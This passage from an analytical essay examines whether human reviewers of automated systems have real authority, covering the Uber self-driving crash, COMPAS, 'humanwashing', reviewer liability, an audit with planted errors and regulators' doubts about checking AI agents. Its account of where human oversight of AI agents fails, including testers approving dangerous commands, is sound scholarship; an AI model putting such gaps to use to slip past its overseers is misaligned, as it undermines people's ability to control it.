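According to the NTSB, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software disregarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

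The software registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take over. Even then, it did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to make an emergency stop only if that could prevent the crash. By a rough calculation, if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, as hard as Uber's settings allowed, it would have hit at 10 to 20 miles an hour instead of 39, depending on how quickly the brakes took hold.

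The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled to avoid possible radar interference with its equipment. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

Vasquez could have prevented it too. The street was lit well enough to see Herzberg, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start braking. But Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a different phone.

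About five months before the crash, Uber had made such a lapse more dangerous by reducing the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

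Prosecutors held only the operator, Vasquez, criminally responsible for the death of a woman hit by a self-driving Uber car. One county attorney's office found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, according to KQED's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car*. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, Shepardson reported for Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

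Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) quotes the prosecutor as saying that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because, with only one employee in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually. Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family, according to JOLT Digest, and Arizona's governor barred the company from further testing in the state.

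Vasquez is a hard case for Elish's theory because she had most of what the Three Mile Island operators lacked. She could see the road, knew how the system worked, and had the time and the means to stop the car. If the NTSB is right that she was watching a television show, it is fair to blame her for that. Blaming Tesla's robotaxi monitors, who sat in the passenger seat without a wheel or pedals, would have been much more clearly misplaced.

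The theory fits Uber's part better. The company relied on one person to keep watch for hours, which people do badly, after removing the second operator and the automatic braking that might have compensated. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports a similar warning from the legal scholar Fink that human overseers may become a "liability sponge" and that other safeguards may weaken as oversight increases. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it made changes that no operator could have made. It put two operators in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed cameras that alerted operators who looked away.

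One way to divide the responsibility between Vasquez and Uber is to ask how other operators would have behaved in Vasquez's place. If nearly all of them would have kept their eyes on the road, the failure was mostly Vasquez's, but if many would have stopped watching, Uber had designed a job that ordinary people could not do. Recordings from Uber's other cars could have helped answer this if supervisors had watched them.

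### Cover for the people who chose the system

A nominal reviewer can also protect a system from criticism before anything goes wrong. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the promise of human review lets agencies adopt tools they could not otherwise justify. Green thinks an agency that expects its staff to override an algorithm often should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

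Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The court worried about errors and bias but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and raises the concerns the court set aside if it does. This argument is slightly too simple, since a score could reasonably decide some borderline cases and make no difference in this one. But the court had little evidence that judges could limit the score's influence to such borderline cases.

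Having a reviewer also lets an organisation take credit for the algorithm's successes and pass on the blame for its failures. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, called it only a "second opinion" for staff to review. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work and said that facial recognition had not failed, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated further but had not chosen the software.

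The best argument for pairing an imperfect algorithm with an imperfect reviewer is that together they may still decide better than the people who made the decisions before. Allegheny County's call screeners caught many scores that were too low, and they would still have made mistakes without the tool. This is a good reason to keep a system only if the agency has tested it together with its reviewers, rather than assuming they will catch the mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor also warns against adding a human to deflect accountability.

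### Humanwashing

Companies can get some of the same protection from the phrase "human in the loop." Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare its use to greenwashing, in which a company advertises its environmental virtues and keeps quiet about the damage it does. They define humanwashing as language that puts a system in the best possible light without disclosing uncomfortable facts about its downsides.

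Early systems with a human in the loop contained an actual loop. A remotely operated robot sent sensor readings to a person, who sent instructions back to its motors. In a loan decision, by contrast, information comes in from many sources and a decision goes out, usually with no return path. An applicant who is told that someone is "in the loop" therefore can't tell from that what the person can see, when they can intervene, or whether intervening has any effect.

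Wilson and colleagues want to drop the metaphor for such decisions, but this goes further than necessary. Under Baum and Laux's definition, the phrase at least means that the process stops if the person does nothing. The phrase becomes a problem when a company uses it to imply that the person also catches errors.

To spot humanwashing, Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person is supposed to have and whether anyone has evidence of it. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, in which humans and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations did worse than this standard on decisions and better on creative tasks. The standard is demanding, because a combination can fall short of it and still beat the weaker of the two.

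The suggested test could also flag an honest organisation, such as a hospital with an excellent reviewer whose effect nobody has measured. A lack of evidence is a good reason to ask questions, but it does not show that anyone intended to mislead.

### When the person who signs is liable

Civil courts may have to decide how much a signature matters. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a trial in which 40 clinicians read scans for a torn knee ligament. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. If one of them had signed a wrong diagnosis for a real patient, the patient might have sued.

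Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta argues that a signature alone should not make the clinician liable, in a comparison of Spanish and French law described in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026). Where liability depends on fault, the court should ask whether the clinician could really control the process and whether they used that control. Silva Urdaneta proposes four conditions for effective control:

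- access to the relevant information
- a working understanding of the system
- a real possibility of contradicting it
- effective power to intervene

These conditions overlap heavily with the four parts of authority, and a "real possibility" of contradiction could include protection from reprisals. A clinician who lacked them would have a defence, but one who had them and ignored an obvious error could be at fault, much as Vasquez was for not watching the road.

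The patient would still have to prove that the poor review caused the harm. Courts can sometimes compensate a patient for losing a chance of a better outcome. Suppose a proper review would have caught the mistake 60% of the time, and the mistake cost the patient €20,000. A court that took this approach could award €12,000.

If the clinician had no control, the court would have to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered, such as the design of the software or the number of scans per shift. Liability would not pass automatically to the clinic or the software's maker. Silva Urdaneta treats Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act as a possible guide to how much care the law expects, but not as a separate basis for liability.

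The same case could end differently in France and Spain because their rules on employers and evidence differ. In France, an employee who stays within the limits of the job is generally not personally liable to outsiders, who must sue the employer. Spain's civil code allows claims against the employee and lets the employer escape liability by proving that it took proper care. An employee in Spain therefore has more reason to refuse to sign for a review they had no time to do.

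This approach is fair to the person who signs but can be hard on the victim, who may not know whether to blame the clinician, the clinic or the manufacturer. In February 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made victims' claims easier to prove. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, in some technically complex cases. But those rules apply to defective products, so they would not help a patient harmed by an overworked clinician using sound software.

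### What people know about the role

Most of these arguments depend on whether the public knows what the person can do. Delhi's metro said its attendants were there to provide confidence and assistance, and passengers could value them for that. If the cable car company advertises its powerless attendant as a safeguard, riders may accept a danger they would otherwise refuse, and the town may see no need to demand a better brake.

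Telling riders that the attendant cannot stop the cabin could remove some reassurance, but only reassurance that depended on deceiving them. A rider who learns this might drive up the mountain instead, even though the road is more dangerous. The company can answer that fear with evidence of the cabin's safety, and many riders would still be glad of the attendant's companionship and help.

The people in these roles also need an honest account of their job. A reviewer who knows that the job is only to explain decisions can refuse to sign as the person who made them. If the employer has put that limit in writing, a court or a journalist will also find it harder to blame the reviewer alone.

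An accurate description of someone's powers can still be misleading. Vasquez could have braked but did not, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command they could have refused. Anyone relying on such a person needs to know whether people in that position are allowed to step in and how often they do.

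## What gives a reviewer real authority and how to check it

An employer can change most of the conditions that leave a reviewer powerless, and an outsider can check whether it has done so.

### What each condition takes

Sterz and colleagues say an effective overseer needs causal power, knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. In their account, people with the first three are morally responsible for the result, and they become effective overseers if they also want to reduce the risk. An employer who withholds the power or the knowledge therefore cannot fairly blame the overseer.

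Causal power is the easiest condition to supply and test. A factory robot may need a stop button, while someone who oversees university admissions software may only need the ability to ignore its output and report problems to the supplier. But the control has to work when it is needed, and the attendants' buttons did not during the Docklands Light Railway's door trials.

A reviewer's knowledge depends largely on having evidence that did not come from the machine, such as the phone calls and family records that Allegheny County's screeners could use. Sterz and colleagues also recommend training that shows people the system's mistakes before they start overseeing it. They cite research in which such training helped people recognise these errors later, but concede that the benefits of training have been inconsistent.

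Exhaustion and boredom can take away a person's self-control, so the design of the job matters. Sterz and colleagues want the work to be motivating and not too demanding. They warn that people in a badly designed job may override outputs just to feel needed. Fatigue may be one reason testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

A reviewer's intentions depend partly on their other duties. A personnel manager who must invite the best candidates and also keep the software fair may find that the two duties conflict. Fear of consequences can also influence a reviewer's intentions, though this is where the evidence is weakest. Some local managers in Poland discouraged caseworkers from overriding the software, but nobody measured how many more errors the caseworkers would have stopped if they had felt safe overriding it.

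In October 2026 Crick proposed three tests for having a human in the loop: controllability, authority and contestability. Crick argued that an arrangement that fails any of them can disguise delegation to the machine. Crick treats control as a property of the whole arrangement, not of an override button. It depends on whether people have enough information and time, understand how the system might fail, can technically intervene, and are allowed to do so by the organisation's rules. Crick also wants the person affected by a decision to receive notice and reasons, and to be able to challenge it and obtain redress.

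Sterz and colleagues focus more on the overseer's state of mind, and Crick more on the person affected by the decision. A rent office could meet all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions and still send the cleaner a refusal that doesn't mention software or explain how to appeal. Another could run an excellent appeals service while its reviewer's mind wanders by the 300th file. Crick also asks directly what happens to people who disagree with the system, which Sterz and colleagues consider mainly through its effect on intentions.

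### Judging the case before seeing the machine's answer

One way to prevent anchoring is to hide the software's answer until the reviewer has reached a view. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case first partly countered anchoring, though they liked the system less.

A newer experiment was less encouraging. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study from November 2026 in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. As the researchers reduced the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Physicians who formed their own view first did no better overall. In the final block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

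In the final block, the AI was always wrong, so physicians could be right only by disagreeing with it. Their 58% accuracy means that they rejected its answer more often than not. But the researchers had also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, which may have impaired the physicians' own first judgments. Forming a view first is unlikely to help people who cannot judge the case well unaided. The study was also small, covered a single skill, and included many physicians still in training.

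Only six of the 48 physicians volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. People can evidently correct a machine's individual errors without noticing that it has got worse. An organisation therefore needs someone to watch for patterns across cases, even if its reviewers handle individual cases well.

### Smaller caseloads and reasons for agreeing

The hypothetical rent reviewer has 72 seconds for each of 400 files. The city could hire more reviewers or give each one fewer files. Sterz and colleagues suggest software that selects the outputs most in need of review. If the software chose 100 of the 400, the reviewer would have nearly five minutes for each.

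One such method is *conformal prediction*, in which the software proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically, and if it has several, a person picks from them. In some tasks, people who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people who could choose any answer.

This works only if the software correctly identifies doubtful cases. The cleaner's mistaken score was well above the threshold for refusal, so the software might classify her case as clear and never send it to a reviewer. The city could guard against this by also giving reviewers a random sample of the files the software classified as clear.

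There is little direct evidence on the effects of smaller caseloads. Time pressure plausibly makes people miss things, but a reviewer with four extra minutes still needs a reason to spend them on the file.

Another remedy is to ask reviewers for written reasons whether they agree or disagree with the software, so that overriding it no longer means extra paperwork. Sterz and colleagues think having to justify a decision can also make people more attentive, though it can add stress. These claims rest on argument rather than measurement.

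Requiring reasons for every decision can also backfire. If the rent reviewer spent 30 seconds writing a note on each file, the time left to read the file would fall from 52 seconds to 22, and the reviewer would soon be pasting in the same sentence each time. Unless the city also cuts the caseload, it would do better to make disagreement quicker, for example by letting a reviewer mark a file "income counted twice" in a few seconds and pass it to a colleague with time to investigate.

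### Three months of overseeing a learning assistant

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, published in October 2026, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who did oversight as part of their ordinary jobs. All were advanced students in computing-related fields. The course had introduced an AI learning assistant, a chat program that 159 students used for weekly exercises. Besides teaching and grading, the tutors read anonymised chats and commented on at least five a week, saying how the assistant should have behaved.

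Over three months, the researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, held two workshops and collected four rounds of questionnaires. The tutors had plenty of freedom and found the workload manageable, but they found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students.

In the ninth week the researchers made six changes:

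- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a way to save conversations for later
- an inbox with feedback on the tutors' own comments
- a page for sharing and discussing conversations with other tutors
- a way to send messages to students
- a revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' earlier comments

The tutors most valued the filter and the sharing page. All but one reported a greater sense of mastery than before, and the other reported no change. But they still doubted that their comments mattered, and they rated the work as somewhat less tolerable than before, perhaps because the end of term was busy. They had the new interface for only about three weeks, and eight participants are too few to draw firm conclusions from the ratings.

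The tutors' doubts were reasonable, since the researchers used the comments to change the assistant only once. Until then, they had almost no causal power over the assistant. The study concluded that when overseers never see their interventions reach the system or the people it affects, the cause is "not an interface problem but an oversight problem".

The tutors also lacked a common standard. One realised they had treated something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. An interface can show tutors where they disagree, but the teaching team still has to decide how much help the assistant should give. Without a standard, nobody can say how many errors the tutors caught. The study did not measure this, so it is better evidence about what keeps overseers engaged than about what makes them accurate.

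### What an outsider can check

An auditor, journalist or regulator can start checking whether a reviewer has real authority by looking at the time spent on each decision. Short times are more informative than long ones, because nobody can read a 14-page file in eight seconds, but a file left open for ten minutes may not have been read either. The auditor should look at the individual times as well as the average, which could combine hundreds of instant approvals with a few long investigations. A reviewer who spends as long on a two-page file as on a 40-page one is probably not reading either of them.

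The auditor can then compare the reviewer's decisions with what happened later. If applicants won most of their appeals against refusals the reviewer approved, the reviews were probably poor. But applicants who never appeal leave no such evidence, and those who appeal may have unusually strong cases. A fairer test is to have an experienced caseworker re-examine a random sample of approvals and overrides without knowing what the software or the reviewer decided.

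The auditor can use staff records and confidential interviews to find out what happened to reviewers who disagreed with the software. The auditor could compare the pay, shifts and contract renewals of reviewers who often overruled it with those of reviewers who rarely did. Some who often overruled it may have received poor appraisals because their overrides were wrong, so the best evidence comes from cases in which the reviewer was right and was still punished. Finding no such cases proves little if no reviewer has ever disagreed with the software.

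All of this requires access to the organisation's records. Colorado's rule puts the burden of proof on the company, which at least gives companies a reason to keep some of those records.

### An audit with 50 planted errors

The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer stops, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. Suppose an auditor adds 50 invented applications to the rent reviewer's files over ten working days. In each, the software recommends refusal because of a mistake that can be proved from the file, such as a pay slip counted twice. The reviewer handles 4,000 files in that time, so only one in 80 contains a planted error, which is unlikely to raise suspicion. The city sends no letters for these applications.

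The auditor counts an error as caught if the reviewer noticed it, and as stopped if the refusal did not go through. The auditor learns what the reviewer noticed from a "doubtful" box on the screen and an interview at the end of each day. The reviewer catches 12 of the 50 errors, but only five of the refusals are stopped.

| Result | Number | Where the failure lies |
|---|---|---|
| Not caught | 38 | Information, time or skill |
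| Caught but not stopped | 7 | Power or protection |
| Stopped | 5 | No failure |

The city could truthfully say that a person had reviewed all 50 applications, although that person stopped only 10% of the errors.

To find out why the reviewer missed 38 errors, the auditor could give the same files to similar reviewers and allow ten minutes for each file. If they catch 40 of the 50 errors, the main problem is lack of time. If they catch only about 12, as the first reviewer did, the auditor could highlight the two pay slips and ask what is wrong. Reviewers who then see the mistake need a better screen, and those who still miss it need training.

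The auditor should investigate the other seven errors differently. If the reviewer rejected the refusal and a supervisor restored it, the reviewer lacked power. If the reviewer had doubts but approved the refusal anyway, the auditor should ask why. The reviewer may have feared a bad appraisal, or just wanted to avoid the five minutes of paperwork that an override requires.

An audit of this size gives only rough figures. The reviewer caught 24% of the errors, but the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. The reviewer stopped five of the 12 caught errors, or 42%, but this rate is even less certain, with a range of about 19% to 68%. The auditor can be confident that most errors get through, but would need many more planted errors to learn how often the reviewer's doubts lead to action.

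The auditor must also check how many correct recommendations the reviewer rejects, since a reviewer who rejected everything would stop all 50 errors. The planted mistakes should resemble real ones, because a reviewer who is good at spotting duplicate pay slips may still miss a misread date of birth.

The auditor could test for discrimination, which single planted errors cannot reveal, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent nationality and comparing the results. Where people disagree about the right answer, as the tutors did, the organisation must agree on a standard before anyone can plant an error.

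### Making the institution answer for the system

If reviewers stop only five errors in 50, the city can try to improve their working conditions or rely on them less. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green argues for moving from human oversight of individual decisions to "institutional oversight", which has two stages. In the first, an agency must justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and if it proposes human oversight as a safeguard, it must give evidence that this oversight works. In the second, the agency must publish its justification, and it cannot use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review the justification and the proposal has won democratic approval.

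Green would not let human oversight justify using an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is badly suited to the decision. Green also would not ban algorithms or remove people from decisions altogether. Under this proposal, the rent office would have to run something like the audit before launching the software. A result of five in 50 would make it hard to present the reviewer as a safeguard.

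The proposal has weaknesses. An agency that wants the software will write the justification itself, and few members of the public will read it. The evidence can also go out of date. A reviewer who did well in a trial with 100 files a day may do badly a year later with 400, so the city would have to repeat the audit whenever the software or the workload changed.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from a similar worry that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. According to Crick, Laux responds by looking at the institution around the reviewer, including its incentives and capacity, which determine whether oversight is real or ceremonial.

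Financial regulators have also begun to doubt that a person can check everything an AI system does. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, thought it more important to retain overall accountability. Firms had raised the problem themselves at roundtables summarised by the Bank of England (2026), where participants said that the rise of AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop.

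Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a conference in June that relying on a person in the loop for every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. If an agent made 10,000 payments an hour and each check took 30 seconds, a bank would need more than 80 people checking without a break.

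The FSB's consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists 12 practices for financial institutions. The first four concern the whole organisation, including board oversight and clear responsibilities at every level. The tenth is human oversight of particular uses, which the FSB wants to suit each system's risk, autonomy and complexity. The practices are voluntary, and institutions can choose among them. Human oversight remains one safeguard among several, so the regulators have changed its role more than they have rejected it.

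Some of the alternatives rely on machines. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB's recommendations. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by a software vendor, argues that people should set limits on an AI system in advance, and that the system should enforce them and keep a record. People then exercise their authority when they choose the limits. This works well for actions they can foresee, such as payments above a certain amount, but less well for a mistake nobody has thought of.

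### Who protects the person in the single case

The main objection to institutional oversight is that it may do nothing for the person whose case goes wrong. The city could publish a careful justification, win public approval and make a senior official accountable for the software's error rate. The software would still count the cleaner's corrected pay slip twice, and nobody would have to read her file before the refusal went out. The official might lose a bonus at the end of the year, but that would not help the cleaner pay this month's rent.

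Green might reply that the existing reviewer rarely protects her either. Institutions are well placed to deal with errors that repeat. Suppose 12 of the rent office's 20 daily errors come from duplicate pay slips. If the public review made the city fix this fault, it would prevent all 12, four times as many as the hypothetical reviewer corrects in a day.

The other eight errors may each have a different cause, and no general fix will correct them all. Those applicants need someone who can look at each file and change the result. Holding the top official accountable could help by giving the official a reason to pay for enough reviewers, but the official could still meet an overall error-rate target while leaving unusual cases wrong.

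Crick's contestability test deals with part of this gap. If the cleaner learns from the refusal letter that the software counted two payments for March, she can point out the mistake herself, and she knows her wages better than any reviewer. But not every applicant will understand the letter, meet the deadline and have the confidence to object. Whoever hears the appeal also needs the authority to change the decision.
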